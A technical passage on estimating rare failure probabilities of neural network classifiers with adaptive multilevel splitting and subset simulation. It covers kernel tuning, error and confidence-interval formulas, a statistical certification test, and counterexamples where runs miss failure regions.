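On the harder MNIST case, both gradient methods underestimated the failure probability with one move per step but came close to the reference with five. The Crank–Nicolson version also underestimated it with few moves. Since this version differs from the gradient methods only in its kernel, the gradient accounts for much of the improvement. On ResNet18, the Crank–Nicolson version was less obviously biased but varied more between runs. It performed badly on the linear unit at a failure probability of 10⁻¹².

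Langevin moves did slightly better than Hamiltonian moves on MNIST. Since a Langevin move is a Hamiltonian move with one step, a well-tuned Hamiltonian kernel should do at least as well. Tit and colleagues suspect their automatic choice of the number of steps was far from optimal.

Counting each gradient as two network runs gives a rough estimate of how much Langevin moves reduce the number of runs on the harder MNIST case. Hard-threshold splitting needs about 15 rounds of 500 moves to reach 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 7,500 runs per particle. A linear unit with the same failure probability would need about 20 steps of β at an effective sample size of 85%. With five Langevin moves per step, that makes about 200 runs per particle, nearly 40 times fewer. The reduction is smaller for more common failures. In the linear test case, 1,000 particles with five Langevin moves at each of 12 steps need about 120,000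 runs, the same as the hard-threshold version with 20 random moves.

Two features of the comparison favour the gradient methods. First, the reference probabilities came from the Hamiltonian version itself, so they would omit any failure region that it misses. An independent check by plain sampling would have been feasible for so small a network, since estimating a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with a 10% error takes about 600 million runs. Second, the plots show the average logarithm of the estimates, which is below the logarithm of the true value when the estimates vary but are correct on average. Tit and colleagues say that such underestimates partly reflect high variance. But this variance cannot easily explain why the hard-threshold estimates rose so steadily with M.

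The four methods also don't include hard-threshold splitting with the Crank–Nicolson move, which is an obvious candidate. Webb and colleagues' code adds uniform noise to all pixels at once, so it may need some of its 500 moves because of that kernel rather than the hard threshold.

The gradient method requires access to the network's weights, and the network must be differentiable almost everywhere with respect to its input. As with the 2019 algorithm, its guarantees hold only for large numbers of particles. The proof that its estimate is unbiased assumes the β values are fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses them based on the particles.

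More recent work has mostly changed other parts of the method. None of the kernels above reliably crosses between separate failure regions, and Kanjilal and Bect (2026) address this in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* by changing the levels. *Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* instead studies which kernel settings are best. It derives how the correlation between successive samples changes with those settings, in terms of the gradient of the score, and applies the result to the Crank–Nicolson move. Such formulas could eventually replace the current acceptance-rate rules.

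### Setting the step size

For each kernel, there is a target acceptance rate or another quantity to tune:

| Kernel | What to aim for | Network runs per move |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 23% accepted (44% with one input) | at most 1 |
| Component-wise | 30–50% accepted | 1 |
| Crank–Nicolson | about 44% accepted | 1 |
| Langevin | about 57% accepted | 2 |
| Hamiltonian, n steps | longest average squared jump | 2n |

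The random-walk and Langevin rates come from theory for smooth distributions with many inputs and no cut-off. They are less reliable inside splitting, where the level check causes extra rejections. The other two rates come from experiments on subset simulation. Papaioannou and colleagues found that the best rate for the Crank–Nicolson move was near 44% on three problems with 100 inputs. They suggest this is because the level check depends only on the score, a single number, so the chain behaves as if it had one input.

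A fixed step size cannot maintain these acceptance rates, because a step that suits the first level is too large for the tenth. But changing the step size during a run can distort the distribution. Suppose a chain halves its step whenever the level check rejects a candidate. Its steps become smallest near the cut-off, where rejections are most common, so it stays there too long and produces too many low scores.

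Zuev and colleagues avoid this by keeping σ constant within each chain. They run a few chains, measure the acceptance rate, and then change σ for the next few. Papaioannou and colleagues do the same for the Crank–Nicolson move, with adjustments that shrink over time. They process 10–20% of the chains at a time, in random order, and after the i-th group they update a scaling factor λ by

ln λ ← ln λ + (a − 0.44)/√i,

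where a is the group's acceptance rate. The step size b is λ times a starting value, capped at 1. If λ is 0.6 and the first group accepts only 20% of its candidates, λ falls to about 0.47. The next level starts with the final λ of the previous one. With 100 inputs, this adaptive version had a smaller error than the fixed Crank–Nicolson move and the component-wise rule at every failure probability tested, and the gap was widest for the rarest failures.

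They also tried giving each input its own step size b, based on how much that input varies among the survivors. An input that strongly affects the score varies little among the survivors and gets small steps, while an irrelevant one can change completely at each move. This helped when two of 100 inputs dominated the score. When all inputs matter about equally, separate values of b only add noise, so a single b is a better default for an image with thousands of pixels.

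A stricter option is to tune b at each level in a trial run and use those values in the main run without further tuning, interpolating between them because the main run's levels will differ slightly. The main run's particles then cannot influence their own step sizes.

### Choosing the number of moves

The acceptance rate is not enough to determine whether M is large enough. Each accepted Crank–Nicolson move multiplies the contribution of the old position by √(1 − b²), which is 0.954 for b = 0.3. If the chain accepts half of its candidates, a particle keeps 62% of its starting position after 20 moves and 9% after 100. These percentages hold for all directions that do not affect the score.

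The score can decorrelate from its starting value much faster than the input does. In the linear test case, most particles above a level of 4 score between 4 and 4.7, so a step with b = 0.3 can carry a particle across much of this range. Comparing only the scores before and after the moves could therefore suggest that the particles have mixed when their inputs are still mostly copies. This is harmless if the score depends on only one direction, as in the linear case. In a real network, other directions may start to matter at higher levels, so it is safer to also measure the correlation between old and new inputs.

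Tit and colleagues' algorithm can stop moving the particles once such correlations are low enough, but they turned this rule off in their experiments and used a fixed M. A simple alternative is to double M until the estimate stops rising. Adding particles does not fix an M that is too small, because every particle still tends to stay near its parent.

Subset simulation uses far fewer runs per level. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) gives the total for K levels as N + N(1 − ρ)(K − 1). The linear test case with seven levels would need 6,400 runs, compared with 121,000 for 20 moves per particle. Even if 20 moves make the particles independent, subset simulation needs fewer runs for the same error as long as 1 + γ is below about 19. But each of its chains takes only nine steps from a survivor, so a slow kernel leaves all the particles close to the same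 few inputs.

For a network with standard normal or uniform noise, the Crank–Nicolson move with an adapted b is a sensible first choice, since it needs only forward passes and has one setting. Gradient moves become worthwhile when estimates keep rising as M grows into the hundreds. Comparisons should count their backward passes, as Tit and colleagues do, and also their memory use. Backpropagation stores the network's intermediate results, so fewer particles fit on a graphics processor at once, and gradient moves may reduce computing time by less than they reduce the number of runs.

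## Choosing the number of particles and levels, and stating the error

A splitting run divides a budget of network evaluations among particles, levels and moves. If the moves turned every copy into an independent draw from above the current level, a short calculation would give the error of the estimate. This calculation helps the user divide the budget and gives the smallest error margin they can honestly report.

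### The error with perfect draws

Suppose the levels are fixed in advance and the N particles at each level are independent draws from above the previous one. Each estimated factor is then a plain Monte Carlo estimate of the true factor p_k, with variance p_k(1 − p_k)/N. The average of its square is its variance plus the square of its mean, or p_k² × (1 + (1 − p_k)/(N p_k)). Because the factors are independent, these averages multiply. Subtracting p² from the product and dividing by p² gives

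(relative error)² = (1 + (1 − p₁)/(N p₁)) × … × (1 + (1 − p_K)/(N p_K)) − 1.

When the individual terms are small, this is close to their sum:

(relative error)² ≈ (1 − p₁)/(N p₁) + … + (1 − p_K)/(N p_K).

In the linear test case with N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the sum and the exact product both give the 24% error used earlier.

With ρ = 0.1, each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds 9/N to the squared error, which makes N easy to choose. A 10% error in the test case takes about 5,650 particles, or 680,000 network runs at 20 moves per level. The same error for a failure probability of 10⁻¹², which is about 290,000 times smaller, takes 10,800 particles and 2.4 million runs, or 3.5 times as many runs.

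Uneven levels waste particles. Reaching 10⁻⁴ in two steps of 0.01 gives a squared error of 198/N, while steps of 0.1 and 0.001 give 1,008/N. For a fixed number of levels K, the error is smallest when every factor equals p^(1/K), and the sum is then K(p^(−1/K) − 1)/N. This falls as K grows. Since p^(−1/K) is e^(ln(1/p)/K), which is close to 1 + ln(1/p)/K for large K, the limit is

(relative error)² ≈ ln(1/p)/N.

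For the test case with 1,000 particles, the limit is the 12% error found earlier for the ideal score, half the error with ρ = 0.1. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding variance as the lowest that splitting can achieve for large N.

### Replacing one particle at a time

The adaptive algorithm reaches this limit by discarding only the lowest-scoring particle in each round. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) derived the exact distribution of the resulting estimate in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*.

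A particle's progress is Λ = ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a random input scores higher than the particle. If the score has no ties, Λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the network. The smallest of N such independent values is exponential with mean 1/N. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, once a fresh draw has replaced the lowest particle, all N particles are again independent exponentials that start from the new level. The level therefore rises in independent steps that average 1/N until it reaches failure at ln(1/p). The number of replacements J this takes follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), which is about 15,000 in the test case.

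The estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J. For a Poisson variable J with mean μ, the average of a^J is e^(μ(a−1)) for any number a. Setting a = 1 − 1/N gives e^(−ln(1/p)) = p, so the estimate is exactly unbiased for any N of at least 2. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives the average of the squared estimate, and from it

(relative error)² = p^(−1/N) − 1,

which is close to ln(1/p)/N when N is much larger than ln(1/p).

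### The work needed for a given error

Discarding fewer particles per round lowers the error but takes more rounds. Settings can be compared fairly by the product of work and squared error, which stays roughly constant as N changes because doubling N doubles the work and roughly halves the squared error. The table gives this product for the test case with 1,000 particles, counting each initial draw and each refreshed particle as one unit of work. The last two columns compare refreshing only the replacements with refreshing every particle, which is what Webb and colleagues do.

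| Share kept per round | Rounds of moves | Relative error | Work × squared error, replacements only | Work × squared error, all particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 24% | 370 | 400 |
| 25% | 10 | 18% | 280 | 360 |
| 50% | 21 | 15% | 250 | 480 |
| 90% | 142 | 13% | 240 | 2,300 |
| all but one particle | about 15,000 | 12% | 240 | 230,000 |

The corresponding figure for plain sampling is 1/p, or 3.5 million. When only the replacements move, discarding one particle at a time takes about a third less work than a survival fraction of ρ = 0.1 for the same error. Keeping half the particles gives nearly all of this reduction. When every particle moves, the best survival fraction is between about 0.1 and 0.3.

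*Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* gives the general formula for replacing particles one at a time. For large N, the work times the squared relative error is (ln p)² + ln(1/p), compared with (1 − p)/p for plain sampling. With perfect draws, splitting needs less work for the same error once p is below about 0.166. If each new particle takes 20 network runs, that threshold drops to about 10⁻³.

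These figures don't include waiting time. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 moves per level, a graphics processor scores six rounds of 20 batches in sequence, while replacing one particle at a time takes about 300,000 network runs in sequence.

Running many small populations in parallel shortens the sequence of replacements in each run. *Moving Particles* (2014) shows that, with perfect draws, the total number of replacements over K runs of N particles is Poisson with mean K × N × ln(1/p), so 100 runs of 10 particles are exactly as informative as one run of 1,000. Adding up the replacements from all 100 runs and computing (1 − 1/1,000)^(total) gives the same 12% error in the test case. Averaging the 100 estimates instead gives an error of 19%, and averaging 500 runs of two particles gives 190%. With a real kernel, small populations have another drawback, because each replacement has few survivors to start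 from.

Splitting doesn't suit very small budgets. Bernard and colleagues point out that a run takes far more score evaluations than plain sampling with the same N. With 1,000 network runs in total, 20 moves per level and ρ = 0.1, the test case would allow eight particles. For a score whose maximum rate of change is known, Bernard and colleagues propose dividing the input space into cubes and using the score at each cube's centre to rule it safe, failing or undecided. This gives upper and lower bounds on p. The gap between them shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)) for n evaluations and d inputs. With three inputs, 100 times as many evaluations shrink the gap tenfold. With 784 pixels, halving the gap would take 2⁷⁸³ times as many.

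### What is proved about the estimate

With exact draws, the adaptive estimate is unbiased as long as no two inputs below the failure threshold tie. The proof treats the average estimate as a function of the starting level and conditions on where the first new level falls, which gives an equation for this average. The true probability satisfies the same equation, which has only one bounded solution, so the two are equal.

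The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the algorithm discards the particle lying exactly on the level and multiplies the estimate by the share of particles strictly above it. Webb and colleagues set the level at the score of the ρN-th highest particle and count that particle as a survivor. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, their algorithm multiplies by 0.1, but the unbiased factor is 99/1,000.

If q is the true share of inputs above the new level, the rest of the run has to estimate p/q. The factor is therefore right on average only if it equals 1 divided by the average of 1/q. When the level is the m-th highest of N independent draws, that average is N/(m − 1), so the factor should be (m − 1)/N. Counting the m-th particle as well, which gives m/N, makes the estimate too high by about 1/(ρN) per level. That is 1% per level in the test case, or 6% over six levels, and 3.4% per level for the 300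 particles of the DenseNet experiment. Copying and counting only the particles strictly above the level removes this bias.

If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the kernel mixes poorly, because the survivors follow the right distribution on average and the kernel preserves that distribution. Some users may therefore prefer to find the levels in a trial run and estimate p in a second run with those levels. Unbiasedness alone is a weak guarantee, though, since a method that returns 0 with probability 0.99 and 100p with probability 0.01 is also unbiased.

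Central limit theorems give the size of the error for large N by showing that the estimate's distribution approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√N. Cérou and Guyader (2007) proved one for a fixed survival fraction. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, proved one for a fixed number of discarded particles. Both assume perfect draws. Guyader's fluctuation analysis also covers particles moved by a Markov kernel, under technical conditions on how the kernel behaves near each level.

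For trajectory splitting, Cérou and colleagues proved the theorem behind the committor formula under three main assumptions. The simulation must move continuously, it must go above a level immediately after touching it, and it must have at least some fixed positive chance of reaching failure from every starting point. The second assumption holds if random noise acts directly on the score at every moment. A driving simulation in which noise affects only a car's acceleration doesn't meet this condition, because the distance to a pedestrian then changes smoothly. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, because they generate text one token at a time rather than continuously.

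Cérou and colleagues also bound the average squared error by 6/N. With 1,000 particles, this allows a typical error of 0.08, which is much larger than the probability of a rare failure. For rare failures, the bound therefore shows only that the estimate converges as N grows. They cite *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) for the result that trajectory splitting is unbiased in much more general settings. Unbiasedness doesn't determine the spread of the estimates, so for simulated driving and language models the user has to measure it by repeating the run.

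Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, proved that, with perfect draws, the probability of missing p by more than a given amount falls exponentially with N, and faster than for plain sampling with N samples. In the test case, the Poisson count gives a chance of about 2.5% that the estimate from 100 particles is more than twice the true probability. With 1,000 particles, the chance is below one in a hundred million.

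### A confidence interval on the log scale

The error of a splitting estimate is closer to symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since the estimate is a product. For one-at-a-time replacement, J/N is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p) with variance ln(1/p)/N. An approximate 95% interval for ln(1/p) is therefore

J/N ± 1.96 √(J/N²).

Suppose a run of the test case with 1,000 particles makes 15,200 replacements. Then J/N is 15.2, and its interval runs from 14.96 to 15.44. Raising e to the negative of each endpoint gives an interval for p of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, which contains the true value, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate itself is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With 20 particles, the interval would extend from the estimate by a factor of about 5.5 in each direction, and a symmetric interval on the ordinary scale would have a lower end below zero.

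For larger batches, the variance of ln p̂, where p̂ is the final estimate, is approximately the sum over levels derived above. With ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 particles, the standard deviation of ln p̂ is 0.238, so the 95% interval runs from p̂/1.59 to 1.59p̂, where 1.59 = e^(1.96 × 0.238). For an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the interval is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Both intervals are too narrow if the particles are correlated. Subset simulation widens them through the factor 1 + γ, but a simpler method is to repeat the whole run, say 30 times with different random seeds, and measure the spread. The value to report is the average of the estimates, because averaging their logarithms and converting back underestimates p. For small errors, the average logarithm is below ln p by about half the squared relative error, which lowers the estimate of p by about 3% for a relative error of 24% and about 12% for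 one of 50%. Repetition measures only the random error, so it can't detect a failure region that every run misses.

### How the settings behaved in practice

Webb and colleagues tested their settings on the collision-detection properties with a violation probability above 10⁻⁶·⁵, which plain sampling could measure accurately. They tried survival fractions of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and 100, 250 and 1,000 moves per level, and compared the average estimates with those from plain sampling.

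By the formula above, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 with 10,000 particles should reduce the error for a probability of 10⁻⁶·⁵ from 7.5% to 4.6%. But Webb and colleagues found that a larger ρ added bias, which was worst for the rarest violations. More moves greatly improved the estimates at ρ = 0.25 and 0.5 but made little difference at 0.1. The number of particles made no visible difference. They chose ρ = 0.1, which also ran faster.

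They attribute the bias to slow mixing and to dependence between the particles' starting points, but they did not test why a larger ρ makes it worse. Part of the reason is probably that a larger ρ requires more levels. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶·⁵ takes six rounds of moves at ρ = 0.1 and 21 at ρ = 0.5, and an error in any round carries through to the product. If imperfect moves made every factor after the first 2% too high, the estimate would be 13% too high after six rounds and 52% too high after 21.

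This doesn't explain why more particles did not reduce the bias. If a kernel preserves the distribution above each level, Guyader's theorem implies that the bias disappears as N grows, even with few moves. The bias may therefore come from the automatic step sizes, which depend on where each particle has been and can distort the distribution in a way that extra particles do not average out. More moves per round would reduce the distortion, because each particle's position would depend less on where it started, while more rounds would give the distortion more chances to build up. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

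Raising ρ makes sense only if M is large enough to keep the estimate stable. Even then, there is little reason to raise it when every particle moves at every level, because the table above shows that ρ = 0.5 takes more work than ρ = 0.1 to reach the same error, even with perfect draws.

### Testing whether the probability is below a limit

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether p is below a critical value p_c. The 2021 test by Tit, Furon and Rousset checks this with the one-at-a-time algorithm. The network passes if the lowest particle is still not a failure after m replacements, and fails as soon as every particle is a failure.

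With perfect draws, J has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the network's failure probability. The network passes when J is at least m. The chance of passing falls as p rises, so among networks that should fail the test, it is highest at p = p_c. The user chooses an error rate α and sets m so that a Poisson variable with mean N ln(1/p_c) reaches m with probability α. Every network with a failure probability above p_c then passes with probability at most α.

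For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, Tit and colleagues give the values of m below. The last two columns follow from the Poisson distribution.

| Particles | m | Failure probability at which half of runs pass | Failure probability at which 95% of runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10 | 267 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 | 512 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |

A test with two particles limits false passes as well as one with 20, but it fails many networks that meet the limit. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the limit, would usually fail the two-particle test, though a network with no failing inputs always passes. These false failures result from the small number of replacements, and they matter little if networks are either very safe or clearly unsafe.

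Tit and colleagues checked the formulas on a linear score with normal noise, where exact draws are possible. With p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, the test took 167 score evaluations with two particles and 1,470 with 20. They then applied the test to real networks with the Crank–Nicolson kernel. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it passed nine unsafe cases. Of the six cases that the formal verifier had left undecided, it passed two and found failing inputs for the other four, which proves those four unsafe.

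The test was compared on four MNIST networks with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can prove some images safe but leaves others undecided. The test used two particles, 40 moves per replacement and a critical value of 10⁻³⁵.

| Largest pixel change | Proved safe by DeepPoly | Passed by the test | Time, DeepPoly | Time, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
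| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 1.0 s |

The true share of safe images lies between the two methods' percentages, because DeepPoly never labels an unsafe image safe and the test never rejects a safe one. At a change of 0.1, the share is between 22% and 85%, so the two percentages do not show which method is closer to the truth. Ten repetitions gave the same decision on every image.

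The largest experiment used 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, with a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per replacement. At a pixel change of 0.02, the test passed 71% of the images for MobileNet and 81% for ResNet50. This took about 1,400 network runs per image for MobileNet and 1,500 for ResNet50. At a pixel change of 0.06, the test passed 50% and 59%. No verifier or large plain-sampling run was available to check these decisions.

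Plain sampling would need 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻¹⁵, but it would need no assumption about the network. The splitting test supports a similar claim with about 1,500 runs by assuming that 20 moves produce a fresh draw. Tit and colleagues prove only that the distribution of the levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, provided the proposal can reach every region with some minimum probability. They do not say how many moves a given network needs, so the error rate stated for a pass depends on the kernel.

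## How splitting misses failures and how to check an estimate

A kernel can mix well around each particle and still never cross from one failure region to another. If the early levels discard every particle near a region, the final estimate omits that region's probability, even though the run looks normal.

### Two failure regions on a line

Let the input x be one standard normal number, and let the score be the larger of x − 5 and 3(−x − 4). An input fails when x is at least 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or when x is at most −4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Failure on the left is about 110 times likelier. But at x = 0 the right-hand term is −5 and the left-hand term is −12, so among ordinary inputs those on the right score higher. With levels that each keep a tenth of the inputs, the passing inputs divide as follows:

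| Level | Passes on the right | Passes on the left | Share of passing inputs on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.7 | x ≥ 1.3 | x ≤ −2.77 | 2.8% |
| −2.64 | x ≥ 2.36 | x ≤ −3.12 | 9% |
| −1.79 | x ≥ 3.21 | x ≤ −3.40 | 33% |
| −0.75 | x ≥ 4.25 | x ≤ −3.75 | 89% |
| 0 (failure) | x ≥ 5 | x ≤ −4 | 99% |

Only 2.8 in 1,000 random inputs pass the first level on the left, so the chance that none of 100 particles does is 0.9972¹⁰⁰, or about 75%. If none does, small moves cannot get a particle there later. From x = 1.3, the Crank–Nicolson move with b = 0.3 proposes a normal number with mean 1.24 and standard deviation 0.3, so reaching −2.77 would take a jump of 13 standard deviations. The gap between the two sides also widens at every level.

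The runs that miss the left side behave exactly like the linear test case. They return about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, usually within a factor of two of one another. A 95% interval computed with the formula for perfect draws would exclude the true value.

If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, so the average over all runs is the true value, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Three quarters of the runs contribute almost nothing to that average, so the other quarter must average 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, four times too high. Most of those runs have one particle on the left after the first level. That particle represents 1% of inputs, when the true share is 0.28%. If the moves on the left are also poor, some runs lose that particle later and the remaining ones overshoot by more.

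With 1,000 particles, only 6% of runs miss the left side at the first level. But the part of the estimate that matters depends on about three particles, so the relative error is at least 59%. The formula for perfect draws gives 20% because it assumes the moves can cross the gap. If they can't, reaching 20% takes about 9,000 particles.

Large jumps at the first level are a remedy that needs less computation. With b = 1, the Crank–Nicolson candidate is a fresh random input, and one in ten passes the first level. After 20 such proposals, nearly nine in ten particles have moved at least once, and the chance that none of the 100 is on the left drops from 75% to about 8%. This no longer works by the fourth level, where only one fresh input in 10,000 passes.

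### Breitung's counterexamples

Karl Breitung collected two-dimensional problems of this kind. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017; journal version 2019), he argues that subset simulation extrapolates: the samples move in the direction in which the score rises fastest near the centre of the input distribution, so the estimate is wrong if another direction matters more further out.

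In his piecewise linear example, the system fails if the first of two standard normal inputs exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, so the two failure regions have the same probabilities as in the example above. The score rises quickly with the second input until that input reaches 2, then slowly. It rises slowly with the first input until that input reaches 3.5, then quickly. Most runs therefore follow the second input to the rarer failure.

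*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) ran subset simulation on this problem 100 times, with 500 samples per level and a survival fraction of 0.1. In 77 runs the samples never reached the neighbourhood of the most likely failures, and the other 23 runs tended to overestimate the failure probability. The average estimate was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ given by 10⁸ plain samples, but hardly any single run came close to that value.

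In another of Breitung's examples, a system has two components, one that fails when its input exceeds 5 and one that fails when its input falls below −4. With a linear score for each component, subset simulation gave about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is right. He then replaced the second component's score with an S-shaped logistic function that reaches the failure threshold at the same point. This left the failures unchanged, but he reports that the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

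The printed formula cannot have produced that number. Near the centre, its logistic part is 0.5 away from failure and its linear part is 5 away, so the samples would move toward the logistic part's failures and give the correct answer. The formula has probably lost a scale factor. If the logistic part were 20 times larger, about 93% of runs with 500 samples would have no sample near its failures after the first level. The one-dimensional example shows that the general point holds, but this result needs the correction.

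Breitung also tried a score with four equally likely failure regions, one in each quadrant of the plane. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and one region once. Later tests found that missing regions did not make the estimates too low, contrary to what Breitung expected. When the regions are equally likely, particles in the surviving regions replace those in the lost ones, so the total stays about right. The list of failing inputs is still incomplete, which matters to anyone who wants to fix the failures.

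Siu-Kui Au and Yu Wang had already described a "black swan" problem in their 2014 textbook on subset simulation, where the samples move in the right direction but are not spread widely enough to reach the failure region. They suggest looking for a sudden bend in the curve of estimated probability against level. Breitung objects that this check would not reveal his other cases. He is right about the one-dimensional example, since a run that misses the left side produces the smooth curve of a single bell-shaped tail.

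He concludes that engineers should use subset simulation only when a method not based on it can verify the result. He concedes that more samples and more runs would fix all of his examples, but a user who sees only the output doesn't know when they are needed. He prefers the older engineering approach, which uses optimisation from several starting points to find the most likely failing inputs, then estimates the probability from the shape of the failure boundary around them. For a neural network, a gradient-based adversarial attack can do this search. If an attack finds a failing input that is far from all of the final particles and not much less likely than they are, the run has probably missed a failure region.

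Software developers and other researchers have largely accepted the criticism. The *Subset sampling method* page in the documentation for OpenTURNS, an open-source library for uncertainty analysis, warns that counterexamples exist and advises users to draw on any physical insight they have into the system. Before the journal version appeared, *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Au, examined how the choice of score affects systems with several components.

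Most responses to this problem are new methods. Kinnear and DiazDelaO divide the input space into parts during the run and run a separate subset simulation in each, so that each particle is ranked only against others in the same part. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, replace the Markov chains with importance sampling from several distributions, each of which can concentrate on a different failure region.

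### Directional subset simulation

In May 2026, Kanjilal and Bect proposed giving each direction its own level. Their method, directional subset simulation, assumes standard normal inputs and works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into bins. Each bin is a cone of directions from the centre, and the probability of each bin is known.
2. Draw N random inputs and score them.
3. In each bin, set a level that the top fraction ρ of that bin's particles pass.
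4. Pool the survivors from all bins, copy them back up to N, and move them with the kernel. A candidate may land in a different bin, where it has to pass that bin's level.
5. When a bin's level reaches the failure threshold, record the bin's failure probability and stop exploring it. This probability is the bin's own probability, times ρ for each level passed, times the share of its last particles that fail.
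6. Stop when the unfinished bins could together add no more than 0.1% to the sum of the finished ones.

In the one-dimensional example, the natural bins are x < 0 and x > 0. With 100 particles, about 50 start in each. The left bin's first level is near x = −1.64, and about five of its particles pass it, so the left side can no longer disappear at the first step.

Kanjilal and Bect tested the method on Breitung's piecewise linear problem with ρ = 0.2 and 10,000 runs per setting. Their reference value from 10⁸ plain samples is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. They used two bins and varied the division between them. The diagonal division puts the two failure regions in different bins, while the left–right division leaves the main region in the same bin as half of the smaller one. The last column expresses their root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale as a factor.

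| Method | Particles per level | Average number of runs of the score | Average estimate | Relative error | Typical factor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 78 |
| Diagonal bins | 500 | 4,816 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 133% | 3.2 |
| Left–right bins | 500 | 5,093 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 296% | 76 |
| Standard | 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 5.1 |
| Diagonal bins | 4,000 | 37,845 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 1.5 |
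| Left–right bins | 4,000 | 39,787 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 96% | 5.6 |

The standard method's estimates are almost exactly right on average, but individual ones are usually far off. It also gains nothing over plain sampling, which would have a relative error of 263% with 4,527 runs and 103% with 29,347. The diagonal bins help, since plain sampling would need about 196,000 runs, five times as many, to reach the same 40% error. The left–right bins are no better than no bins.

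On the problem with four equal regions, where the reference value is 1.33 × 10⁻⁶, the directional method with four bins found all the regions but estimated the total slightly less accurately than the standard method. With 4,000 particles, its relative error was 59%, compared with 49% for the standard method, and with eight bins it was 73%. With 500 particles and four bins, the average estimate was 2.12 × 10⁻⁶, or 59% too high. One likely reason is that each bin sets its level from only about 125 particles, and the resulting bias builds up over about eight levels.

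Choosing the bins is difficult for a neural network. Kanjilal and Bect note that the obvious default, one bin for each combination of positive and negative inputs, gives far too many bins in high dimension, such as 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image. They suggest running the standard method first and clustering its samples to find the important directions, but they have not yet built this in. For an image classifier, the user can more simply make one splitting run for each wrong class and add up the estimates. The score in each run is that class's logit minus the highest other logit. This keeps samples of a common mistake from displacing samples of a rarer one, though displacement can still happen between two separate regions with the same wrong label.

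### Independent repeats

Repeating the whole run measures the random error and is also the first check for missed regions. In the one-dimensional example with 100 particles, five runs have a 24% chance of all missing the left side, but 30 runs have only a 0.02% chance. If a fraction q of random inputs pass the first level near a given failure region, R runs of N particles all miss that region with probability about e^(−qRN). To keep this probability at or below 5%, RN has to be at least 3/q. With the 300 particles that Webb and colleagues used for the DenseNet, a single run would reliably catch only regions where q is at least 1%.

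The user should look at all the estimates, not only their average and spread. On a logarithmic scale they should form a single hump, as Breitung roughly found in 500 runs of a problem with two equally likely regions. Two humps, as in Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 100 runs, mean that some runs miss a region. The few high values are then the informative ones, and discarding them as outliers or reporting the median gives the wrong answer. In the example, the median of 30 runs would be close to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

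Repeated runs can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Parulekar and Liu found little variation between repeated runs on the same target token, yet some of their estimates were far too low because the distribution they had fitted to the model's activations was wrong.

### Surviving ancestors

Each particle can carry the number of the initial input it descends from, with almost no overhead. In the linear test case with 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the final failing particles would descend from about 26 different initial inputs if the draws were perfect, because random copying ends many family lines even when nothing is wrong. If the copies hardly move, particles with the same ancestor survive or are discarded together, and the number of ancestors falls towards one. A count of two or three instead of 26 means that the estimate depends on a few lucky initial inputs.

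The ancestor count is most useful when the user groups the failing particles by kind, for instance by predicted class. In the one-dimensional example with 100 particles, about seven in eight of the runs that find the failures on the left do so through a single ancestor, which explains why they overestimate the failure probability. But a run that misses the left side has enough ancestors to seem reliable, all of them on the right.

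### More moves and more particles

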